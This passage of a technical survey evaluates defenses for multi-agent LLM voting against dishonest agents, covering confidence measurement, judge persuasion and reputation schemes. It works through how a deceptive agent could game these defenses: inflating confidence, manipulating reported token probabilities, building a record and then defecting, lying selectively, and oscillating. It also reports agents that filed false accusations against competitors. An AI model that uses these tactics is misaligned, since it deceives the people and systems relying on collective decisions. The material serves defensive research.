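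4. The receiver reads the remaining answers, with its own scores beside them and the highest first. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is correct.

The experiments ran six rounds. An attacker can still send a confidence of 1.0, but no step uses it.

Dropping answers could cut an agent off from good information, so SAC requires a network with enough connections to be (F+1)-robust. This means that for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent connected to F+1 or more agents outside that set. That agent can drop F outside answers and still have at least one left, so the two sets can't both be cut off from outside answers. A fully connected group of seven meets this condition for F = 3.

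The table shows the results for the same tests as before, again in fully connected groups.

| Test | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81% to 78% | 26% to 34% |
| Commonsense | 83% to 83% | 75% to 80% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% to 67% | 67% to 72% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% to 93% | None in group |

SAC withstands this attack much better than CP-WBFT, but the comparison makes SAC look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the attackers sent answers to different questions, which should be easy for a receiver to reject. A plausible wrong answer with a convincing argument would be a harder test. Second, CP-WBFT is a weak baseline. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100% on HMMT-25, where SAC scored 93%. SAC did improve on no discussion on MATH-500, where it raised the strong agents from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

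The commonsense result is also less stable than the table suggests. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 83% to 67% after the first round, moved between 70% and 80% over the next four, and returned to 83% only in the last round. If the experiment had stopped one round earlier, it would have shown a loss of 13 points instead of none.

### What self-judging costs

SAC needs far more computation than a simple vote. In a fully connected group of seven with one attacker, each of the six honest agents scores six incoming answers and its own, then makes one more call to revise. That is eight calls per agent per round, or 288 calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote. Most of those calls have the model solve the problem again. Because the number of scores grows with the square of the group's size, larger groups need much more computation unless they have fewer connections,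 but a group with fewer connections may tolerate fewer attackers.

The method may need fewer than six rounds. On MATH-500, the strong agents reached their final level of about 71% by the second round, and the weak agents had made most of their improvement by the third.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that also moved the scoring away from the agent that wrote the answer. Evaluator agents score the answers, and the system combines their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores cannot move this point far, but the method fails if most evaluators are dishonest. SAC does not combine the judges' scores, so a dishonest judge can corrupt only its own view of the other answers.

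### The defense is only as good as the judges

With SAC, each agent trusts its own judgment instead of what others claim. An agent that is confidently wrong will give right answers low scores and discard them, and it can stay wrong no matter how many good neighbors it has.

On MATH, SAC kept the strong agents from losing accuracy, but it did not help the weak agents recognize a better answer. The weak agents, copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, each received answers from four agents that were right about 80% of the time, yet they improved only from 26% to 34%. Under CP-WBFT, with an attacker present, similar agents rose to 49% because they copied their stronger neighbors without judging them.

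Hu explains why judging is hard. When a model changes its answer under pressure from others, the change is harmful exactly when its first answer was right. Blocking only harmful changes therefore requires determining whether the first answer was right. Hu measured how well this could be predicted from models' confidence and internal signals. The best scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across six families of models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

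SAC requires a receiver to solve the problem again, which can give it information that its first attempt lacked, and Hu lists this among the things that help. But a model that misunderstood a question the first time may misunderstand it again, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. In Hu's experiments on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right usually ended right, while groups that started mostly wrong ended with an accuracy of 32% or less. When only a minority was right, it lost at least 71% of the time.

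When most honest agents get a question wrong, a lone agent with the right answer has to convince judges who share the mistake. SAC would lower that agent's score just as it lowers an attacker's, and reporting high confidence would no longer help the agent. SAC's tests mostly avoided this situation because four of the seven agents were always strong and usually began with the right answer.

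## Can a group measure confidence without asking the agent?

A group can measure confidence without asking the agent if the group's operator runs the models. The operator can read the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, train a small classifier on its internal state, or ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer recurs. On small models, these measures often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but not on every task. They don't constrain an outside party that runs its own model, and they give a high score to an agent that is genuinely confident in a wrong answer.

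### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues apply softmax to the option letters alone and use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the confidence in A is 54.6/65.7, or 0.83.

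Longer answers need a score for the whole sequence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. It then subtracts the log-probability of the same answer to a blank question. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with no question and 0.9 with the real one, the score is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. A "no" that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 scores 0.81, because the question raised its probability more.

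In a third version, called P(True), the model receives its own answer and labels it true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token that stands for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gets this probability by requesting log-probabilities along with the output. P(True) takes one more short call, while the first two versions need almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities they use.

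The obstacle is access to the model's internal data. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating confidence, and 16 of them required token scores or other internal data, so they work only on open models. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. The written reasoning usually determines the answer, so the probability of the final token can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak.

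### A probe on hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. Zheng and colleagues built one for CP-WBFT as follows:

1. They collected answers from a model and labelled each one right or wrong.
2. They took the hidden states from one layer and averaged them over all the tokens in the answer.
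3. They compressed the average from about 4,096 numbers to 256.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns the 256 numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1.

For two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the probes correctly classified 84% to 85% of math answers and 93% to 95% of answers to safety questions. Using only the last token of the answer, instead of averaging over the whole answer, lowered accuracy on math to 73% for Llama 3 but only to 84% for Llama 3.1.

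A probe takes little compute to run but needs full access to the model and a supply of questions with known answers. It also needs tuning. Zheng and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model, and for Llama 3 they chose it separately for each task. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the choice of layer made a large difference on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A probe on the first layer scored a right answer above a wrong one in 62% of comparisons, while a probe on a middle layer did so in 84%.

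### Agreement among repeated samples

The operator can also ask a model the same question ten times. If eight of the answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. This requires only the model's text, so it works with commercial models, but each vote takes ten queries instead of one.

Free-form answers need an extra step because "Paris" and "the capital, Paris" should count as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues sample five responses and use a second model to group those with the same meaning. They add up the sequence probabilities in each group and use the totals to calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across meanings. Higher entropy means lower confidence. This version needs token probabilities as well as repeated samples.

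Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 questions ten times each and got 36.5% of them wrong on all ten attempts. Whenever those ten wrong answers were the same, the model would have received a perfect confidence score.

### Which measure predicts correctness best?

Two studies compared several measures on the same questions. The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The second column of results comes from *The First Token Knows* (2026), which tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. It took its token score from the first token of the answer.

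| Measure | Extra cost per answer | Gemma 3 4B | Three 7–8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few words | 55% | 70% |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | 70% | 82% |
| Hidden-state probe | Small, after training | 81% | Not tested |
| Agreement in meaning | Ten more answers | No comparable figure | 79% |

Gemma's stated confidence did badly because it was at the top of the scale for 97.7% of the questions. The token score is the best option here, since it slightly outperformed ten extra samples and required almost no extra computation.

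The advantage may not carry over to hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample is too small to establish that these differences are real. Stated confidence was better than agreement for choosing which questions to skip. On competition math, none of the three measures was much use.

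### How far stated and internal confidence diverge

Replacing stated confidence with token probabilities would change most agents' weights, because the two are only weakly correlated. Zhang and colleagues compared them question by question for 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Models | Correlation | Average distance (0 to 1 scale) |
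|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.081 | 0.274 |
| Mistral | 0.137 | 0.259 |
| Qwen | 0.180 | 0.218 |
| All base models | 0.118 | 0.241 |
| All instruction-tuned models | 0.172 | 0.271 |

Newer models were not reliably better. In a comparison of matching models, the correlation fell from 0.340 for Qwen2.5 to 0.218 for Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues link the drop to the spread of the stated scores, which narrowed sharply in the 14-billion-parameter base model, leaving little variation to correlate with anything.

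Praising the model in the prompt also weakened the correlation between its stated confidence and its internal probabilities, from 0.27 to 0.13, and raised its stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10. Asking the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference, so an operator that wants those probabilities has to read them directly.

On free-form questions, the correlation between instruction-tuned models' stated confidence and semantic entropy (with its sign reversed) ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 for trivia, but was mostly close to zero for conversations about a passage.

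Token probabilities aren't necessarily more accurate than stated confidence. For base models, they had a calibration error of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 for stated confidence. But for instruction-tuned models, the kind a group would normally use, both measures had an error of 0.29. These models gave their chosen answers an average probability of 0.88, far more than their accuracy justified. Token probabilities therefore need recalibration as much as stated confidence does, though the correction should last longer because an agent can't simply pick a new number in response to it.

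### What an honest group gives up

Switching to token probabilities makes little difference to accuracy in an honest group. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* ran Weighted Stream Voting, its method of adding up recalibrated log-odds, with both kinds of confidence. The table shows how many F1 points the method gained or lost compared with the better agent in each pair.

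| Test | Stated confidence | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college subjects) | +3.8 | +3.6 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| VAST (stance) | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| EZStance (stance) | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Individual models showed larger differences, but in both directions. Stated confidence ranked answers better in roughly 60% of the combinations of model and test. On BoolQ, Phi-4-Mini's sequence probability was clearly better than its stated confidence, while Gemma 2 9B's was far worse. Before recalibration, sequence probability had the lower calibration error on every test except BoolQ, where its error was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for stated confidence.

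This looks less favorable to token probabilities than the results on short factual questions. Part of the reason may be that the stated scores were unusually good, since each was an average of three ratings the model gave after answering. The agents also had no reason to exaggerate. Such a reason would probably have made the stated scores less useful without directly changing the sequence probabilities.

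### Token probabilities in a debate

In a debate, token probabilities depend on an agent's role as well as its certainty. In *The Confident Liar*, an ACL workshop paper, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate what score an essay deserved. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor looked for flaws in its argument. GPT-5-mini then rated both agents' reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence.

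| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between token confidence and rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| How often confidence separated a critical failure from other reasoning | 80.4% | 63.4% |

The Auditor's token probabilities were also about 0.05 lower through the middle of its responses. Keramati and colleagues suggest that criticism can go in more directions than support, which makes each word harder to predict. If so, a vote weighted by raw token probabilities would give critics less weight because of their assigned role.

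These correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, because each is the strongest that Keramati and colleagues found after trying several ways to summarize the probabilities. They also measure agreement with another model's opinion of the reasoning, not whether the essay got the right score. The results don't include the planned tests on math and factual questions, which have checkable answers.

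### The hidden-state probe in CP-WBFT

Zheng and colleagues ran CP-WBFT with stated confidence and with their hidden-state probe, using groups of one strong agent and six weak ones. The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after they copied more confident neighbors.

| Network | Math, stated | Math, probe | Safety, stated | Safety, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 70% to 90% | 14% to 100% | 26% to 30% | 14% to 100% |
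| Chain | 70% to 81% | 14% to 43% | 31% to 31% | 14% to 43% |
| Star, weak agent at center | 67% to 69% | 14% to 29% | 17% to 4% | 14% to 29% |

The group's final answer was always right when the probe measured confidence. With the agents' stated confidence, it was right 90% to 100% of the time on math but only 20% to 40% of the time on safety.

The probe's figures are suspiciously regular. An average of 14% is one agent in seven, which fits a strong agent that was always right and weak agents that were always wrong. The final averages are seven, three and two agents out of seven, which in each case is the strong agent plus its direct neighbors. The probe therefore seems to have scored the strong agent's right answer above its neighbors' wrong ones on every question. That is a good result, but it rests on the same ten hand-picked questions per task.

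The comparison between the two methods is weaker still because the probe read Llama models, while the stated scores came from GPT models. The faulty agents were also weak rather than dishonest, so the test can't show whether a probe would catch an agent that is trying to win.

### What a strategic agent can still do

Measured confidence does stop the simplest form of inflation, in which an agent just asserts a high value. If an agent runs on the operator's hardware, the aggregator can ignore a statement such as "I am 99% sure". *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the environment calculate confidence from token probabilities. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026), a controller does the same for every message between agents, then either blocks messages with low confidence or attaches the score for the receiver to see.

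This protection disappears when an outside party hosts the model, because the group has to rely on the token probabilities the host reports. The host can raise the confidence without inventing a number. Many systems divide the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, so halving the temperature doubles the logits. In the earlier example, they become 8, 4, 2 and 0. The answer is still A, but its confidence rises from 0.83 to 0.98 and its log-odds weight from 1.6 to 3.9. Repeated sampling is no safer, because the host can return the same answer ten times.

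A group that runs the model itself still can't reliably measure its confidence if someone else writes its instructions. A token probability measures how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model told to answer B will probably give B a high probability and repeat it in every sample. Even another agent's message can have this effect. In the conformity experiments described earlier, models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one usually gave the wrong one a probability near 1.

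Training can go further and change what the model believes. An agent trained on false material may hold a wrong answer firmly, and then its stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples will all indicate high confidence in it. A probe might still detect something unusual, but Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary mistakes, and none of these studies tested one on a model trained to defend a falsehood. This isn't confidence inflation, since the agent reports what it believes, but it damages the vote just as much.

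An operator could compare an agent's stated confidence with its internal confidence and treat a large gap as a sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging answers with high stated confidence and low internal confidence. But using the gap to detect dishonesty would raise many false alarms, because the two scores already differ by about 0.27 on average in instruction-tuned models that have no incentive to inflate their confidence.

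A group can also limit how much confidence it accepts from each source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets a trust ceiling for each source and lets the content of a message lower that trust but never raise it. If a vote used this rule, an outside agent with a ceiling of 0.7 would count as 0.7 if it reported 0.99 and as 0.6 if it reported 0.6. Like any cap, the ceiling also limits real experts. The paper's simulations assume that someone has already set the ceilings correctly, which is hard to do for an unfamiliar agent.

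### Letting a judge set the weights

A group could instead ask another model to judge each answer and use that assessment as the weight. In Self-Anchored Consensus, the voting agents do the judging themselves. The agent being judged no longer reports its own confidence, but it still writes the text that the judge reads.

A judge can't learn much from how certain an answer sounds. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedging. Answers with hedging were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without, but hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.56, where chance is 0.5). An agent can also leave out hedges to help its answer win.

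*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested how language-model judges respond to confident falsehoods. One agent explained the correct answer in neutral terms, and another argued for a common misconception with as much conviction as it could. A judge built on the same model picked a winner and rated its own confidence. The five models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and are now old.

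The false argument often won, and the judges were often confident in their mistakes. Agarwal and Khanna break the results down by model, topic and length and give no overall rate. Their main measure weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, so it is a fair guide to what would happen in a weighted vote. For example, if a judge is wrong in 30% of cases with a confidence of 0.9 and right in the rest with a confidence of 0.6, then 39% of the weight goes to falsehoods.

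Judges did best when each argument was limited to about 90 to 120 words. Most of the models were misled more on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky. But the two sides never argued in the same style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of confident language from that of a small model's ignorance of the right answer.

A more recent experiment does separate them, and confident language mattered less than having an explanation at all. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed wrong answers to 14 models that can judge images as well as text. Adding a plain explanation made the judges reject wrong answers 12.7 points less often, and deliberate persuasion had almost the same effect (12.5 points).

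Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. Open models were the most vulnerable, dropping by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by 4 to 13 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at rejecting wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

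How much an assertive tone sways the verdict also depends on the judging procedure. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), rewriting one candidate answer in a more assertive tone shifted the verdict toward that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under the most resistant procedure, and 8 to 14 points under one that rewarded qualities such as fluency and authority.

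An operator could show the judge only the answers, without the explanations. That would remove the agent's chance to persuade, but it would also remove evidence a good judge can use. In the test by Tian and colleagues, combining judges' explanations raised accuracy with the best model and lowered it with the worst.

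## Does weighting agents by past accuracy stop overclaiming?

Weighting agents by past accuracy stops an agent from gaining influence by overclaiming on every question. If the weight depends only on the agent's record, inflating stated confidence has no effect on the vote. But an agent can earn a good record honestly and then use the influence it brings to push a wrong answer. And if the aggregator multiplies the record by stated confidence, as some systems do, overclaiming still increases an agent's weight.

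### From a record to a weight

The usual formula is the Beta reputation score. Jøsang and Ismail proposed it in 2002 to predict the behavior of online sellers, as *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes. If an agent has been right s times in n tasks, its score is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and an agent's score is the average estimate of its accuracy after n results. A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent with 40 right answers out of 50 scores 0.79. A verifier that gives partial credit can add, say, 0.7 to the successes and 0.3 to the failures.

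The aggregator can use the score directly as a weight or convert it to log-odds. Under log-odds weights based on stated confidence, an agent that is right 60% of the time and always claims 1.0 has unlimited weight. A record of 30 right answers out of 50 would instead give it a weight of 0.39, close to the 0.41 that corresponds to its true accuracy. An agent also needs 98 straight right answers to reach a weight of 4.60 through its record, which it could get immediately under stated confidence by claiming 0.99.

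But a record gives an agent the same weight on every question, so some systems keep stated confidence as well.

### Multiplying the record by stated confidence

In DynaTrust, Li and colleagues weight a juror's vote by trust times stated confidence. Trust caps the weight, so an agent with a trust score of 0.6 can't get a weight above 0.6. But below that cap, overstating confidence raises an agent's weight by the same proportion as when the aggregator simply adds up confidences. If that agent's actual confidence is also 0.6, reporting it honestly gives a weight of 0.36, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.60.

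Multiplying trust score by stated confidence also counts an honest agent's ability twice. A well-calibrated agent with 0.8 accuracy has a trust score near 0.8 and an average confidence of 0.8, so its typical weight is 0.64. An agent with 0.65 accuracy that always claims 1.0 has a weight of 0.65. The less accurate agent therefore has slightly more influence, and the honest one has a reason to start overclaiming too. MARGIN avoids this by dividing each report by the agent's usual stated confidence.

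### Building a record and then defecting

An agent that answers 50 questions correctly has a Beta score of 0.98. It would then take 51 consecutive wrong answers to bring the score below 0.5. The table shows how the agent's influence fades on yes-or-no questions with log-odds weights when each opposing agent has a score of 0.6.

| Errors after 50 right answers | Score | Log-odds weight | Opponents it can outweigh |
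|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 3.93 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.24 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.14 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 3 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.495 | −0.02 | 0 |

The overclaiming agent loses most of its influence well before its score falls to 0.5. But it can still outvote five opponents after five straight errors, which may be enough if its goal is to sway only a few important questions.

One remedy is to let old results fade. The Beta system does this with a forgetting factor, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). If each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, seven straight errors would bring the score of an agent with a long perfect record below 0.5. But 13 right answers would then bring it back to 0.8, so the agent could alternate between good and bad behavior, which is called strategic oscillation. Forgetting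 also makes scores noisier for honest agents. With this setting, the score of an agent that is right 80% of the time would typically differ from its average by about 0.08.

The aggregator also has to keep checking agents' answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a version of trust that is set by accuracy on warm-up questions and never changes, so an agent that defects after the warm-up would keep its weight. Another version starts with ten warm-up questions and then updates on a random 20% of later ones. Random checks stop an agent from predicting which answers will count, but they slow the correction. If an aggregator used the Beta formula and checked one answer in five, an agent would make about 255 errors before the aggregator recorded the 51 in the example.

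### Lying only on the questions that matter

An agent that gives false answers less often can keep its record from collapsing. Suppose it answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly and pushes a false answer on the five that matter to its goal. Its score after 100 questions is 0.94, which gives it a log-odds weight of 2.77, enough to outweigh six opponents with scores of 0.6 each. It can continue indefinitely because its record looks like that of an honest agent with 95% accuracy.

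The same strategy also works when the aggregator recalibrates reported confidence, even if it corrects each confidence band separately. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time when it honestly reports 0.95. On a few questions, its actual confidence is only 0.6, but it reports 0.95 anyway. The table shows how much weight those answers get once the aggregator has learned the band's overall accuracy.

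| Share of the agent's 0.95 reports that are inflated | Accuracy in the band | Log-odds weight of each report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 2.63 |
| 25% | 86.3% | 1.84 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 1.24 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 |

An honest report of 0.6 would have a weight of 0.41. If one in twenty of the agent's high-confidence reports is an inflated 0.6, each inflated answer gets more than six times that weight, while the honest high-confidence answers lose only about a tenth of theirs (2.63 instead of 2.94). Recalibration therefore removes the gain from constant inflation but leaves most of the gain from occasional inflation. More data would not help, because the aggregator's estimate of average accuracy in the high-confidence band is already correct, but the aggregator, unlike the agent, cannot tell which reports are inflated.

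### Penalties that grow with each lie

A system can make each failure lower an agent's score more than a success raises it, as DynaTrust does for unsafe actions. If an error counted ten times as much as a right answer, six errors would bring the score of the agent with 50 right answers below 0.5. But the score of an honest agent that is right 90% of the time would settle at only 0.47.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied a related problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their agents compete in a simulated market or fishery and can report one another for breaking the rules, which may get the accused agent removed. Half the agents are badly behaved. In two of the three environments, models trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to do so.

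A mechanism called RepVote gives each agent a Beta score based on how many of its reports turned out to be valid. The score starts at 2/3, and an agent's accusations carry less weight when its score is low. Ye and Steinhardt point out that an agent can "launder" its reputation by mixing valid reports with false ones. A heavier fixed penalty lowers that agent's score, but the score still settles at a stable level.

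Their alternative, EscRepVote, penalizes each false report more heavily than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 failures, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table applies their formulas to four reporting histories.

| Reports so far | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 valid, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
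| 95 valid, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 80 valid, 20 false | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

EscRepVote was better than RepVote at removing bad agents while keeping good ones in 10 of 12 settings. However, these results concern accusations of misconduct, and the rule would not carry over well to votes. Escalating penalties suit acts that honest agents rarely commit, but every honest agent sometimes gives a wrong answer. As the last row shows, an honest voter with 80% accuracy would have almost no influence after 100 questions, and even one with 95% accuracy would fall to 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so honest mistakes had little time to build up.

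### MiniRep: checking the answer beside the record

An agent with a good record can still give a deliberately misleading answer, so *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each answer before the vote. A small language model (1.5 billion parameters) estimates whether the answer is correct. MiniRep combines this estimate with how well the answer agrees with the others, treating copies of the same model as one source. A second, much smaller network checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents already agree.

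MiniRep then multiplies the agent's historical weight by

exp(3(q − m) − 8r)

where q is the estimated quality of the answer, m is the median quality in the group and r is a risk score. For example, an answer with a quality of 0.2 against a median of 0.7, and a risk of 0.1, keeps only a tenth of its agent's historical weight. Answers that the detector flags lose nearly all of it. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of copies, so that three equally weighted copies of one model count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. Finally, it selects seven of the ten agents to vote.

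In the experiments, three of the ten agents were malicious. There were seven types of attack:

- The attackers submit the same random wrong answer, search for the wrong answer most likely to win, or give different arguments for one false conclusion.
- They build a record over 30 honest tasks and then attack on every later task, or attack with only some of their members at a time.
- They change a single arithmetic operation or boundary value in an otherwise honest answer.

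Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared MiniRep with plain majority voting and several reputation rules. TrueSkill rates agents by ranking them against one another, as in online games. EigenTrust normally spreads trust through a network of ratings, and Babylon combines past quality, format compliance and experience into one score. The table shows accuracy on 100 competition math problems and 100 programming tasks, averaged over different mixtures of agents. The attacked columns are also averaged over all the attacks.

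| Rule | Math, no attack | Math, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 59.25% | 43.75% | 79.50% | 51.75% |
| Beta reputation | 55.25% | 54.37% | 76.75% | 73.87% |
| TrueSkill | 51.75% | 48.56% | 77.50% | 71.01% |
| Babylon | 54.25% | 52.54% | 77.00% | 72.20% |
| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% | 76.50% | 77.92% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 77.75% | 78.15% |

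MiniRep scored highest under attack on both tasks, but the conventional rules also held up well. Beta reputation lost 0.9 points on math and 2.9 on programming, compared with 15.5 and 27.8 for plain majority voting. MiniRep lost more than Beta reputation on math, 4.8 points, but still scored higher because it chose better answers with or without an attack. Its lead over Beta reputation fell from 11.5 points without an attack to 7.6 with one.

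MiniRep's small verifier probably explains much of that lead. All the reputation rules learned from the verifier's ratings after each task, but only MiniRep used the ratings before the vote. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not run MiniRep without this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributes. The verifier rated 98% of the planted math answers low quality, but it also gave that rating to about 45% of the other answers, some of which were honest mistakes. The detector flagged only about a third of the planted math answers and a tenth of the planted programs.

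Of the conventional rules, EigenTrust did best on programming and worst on math. Its math scores were close to those from choosing seven agents at random (56.25% without an attack and 43.48% with one). A likely reason is that this version of EigenTrust gives all agents equal weight when none has more positive than negative feedback, and the verifier was harsh on math.

Without an attack, Beta reputation scored 4 points lower than a plain majority vote on math. Choosing seven agents at random lowered the score by 3 points, so most of the 4-point loss came from using fewer agents, not from weighting them by reputation.

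### How the rules coped with defectors

The most important attack here is for agents to build a record of accuracy and then defect. The next table shows how many of 100 programming tasks the groups solved when the attackers defected on every task after the thirtieth. Each group had seven strong agents and three weak ones.

| Rule | No attack | Attackers use stronger models | Random attackers, first set | Random attackers, second set | Attackers use weaker models |
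|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 83 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| Beta reputation | 79 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 80 |
| TrueSkill | 77 | 51 | 64 | 56 | 79 |
| EigenTrust | 79 | 78 | 81 | 79 | 79 |
| MiniRep | 79 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

MiniRep beat the best conventional rule in all four cases. In the four other cases, where only some attackers were active at a time, it won one, tied two and lost one. Its five wins were by 1 to 3 points, or one to three tasks out of 100.

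Beta reputation lost at most four tasks, even though a Beta score falls slowly. This is probably because only the seven agents with the best records could vote, so an attacker lost its vote as soon as seven others ranked above it. An attacker that got the first 30 tasks right would fall behind an honest agent with 80% accuracy after eight errors.

Plain majority voting did so badly partly because of how the experiment compared programs. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code had the same structure, so seven honest agents could easily split their votes, while three attackers submitting the same program would not. On questions with short answers, three attackers out of ten should be much less dangerous.

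These tests also favor reputation because the attackers kept attacking, rather than saving their false answers for a few questions, and the system rated their answers after every task. The experiments assumed that agents keep the same identity and that the system can identify which agents are copies of one model. They did not include debate before the vote or attackers designed to fool the screening models.

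### Sharing credit for the group's answer

A record need not count each agent's own right and wrong answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, judge the group's answer and then divide the credit or blame. Each agent starts with a score of 0.5. After each question, the group gets a reward between −1 and 1, and a judge model estimates how much each agent contributed. The agent's new score is

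old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.5, an agent with a score of 0.5 that contributed 0.4 to a perfect answer rises to 0.6. If the answer was completely wrong, it falls to 0.4. The agents never see the contribution figures, which makes them harder to game. But an agent that correctly objects to a wrong answer gains nothing for being right. At best, the judge gives it little of the blame.

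In the main tests, three of five agents were adversaries that introduced subtle errors. The coordinating model usually did better when it was given the credibility scores. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, the scores raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 10.5 points to 75.5%. They lowered performance in one case, by 7 points, with Mistral agents on open-ended research questions.

Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even when most agents were adversarial. This was possible because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues think the judge's mistakes about which agent contributed what also lowered the credibility results. When they replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K accuracy fell by 54%. A better judge would help, but they acknowledge that it might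 then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

### A separate record for each situation

A single accuracy score can hide that an agent is reliable on one kind of question and not on another. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases an agent's weight on past debates that resemble the current one. Each remembered answer counts in proportion to its similarity to what the agent is saying now. If an agent was right in two cases with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong in a third with a similarity of 0.5, its confidence score is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The other agents see its answer marked "high confidence" if the score is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45.

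This keeps some of the detail that stated confidence provides without asking the agent for a number. Removing the weights lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.2 points for three small models. The weights seem most useful when most agents start out wrong. On engineering questions of that kind, agents that had the right answer abandoned it 25.5% of the time with the weights and 41.0% without them.

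All of these agents were honest. Judging agents by their accuracy on similar questions could, in principle, expose one that lies about a single subject, because a good overall average would no longer hide its failures there. But the aggregator needs a record of earlier lies on similar questions. Jin and colleagues also build the memory in advance and do not update it during testing, so an agent that started lying afterwards would keep its good record.

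### When nobody knows the right answer

The accuracy records described so far all depend on knowing which answers were right. Tests can often settle this for code, but many questions can't be checked, or can be checked only much later. In *Deliberative Curation*, an agent's Beta score instead rises when its vote matches the group's final decision and falls when it does not.

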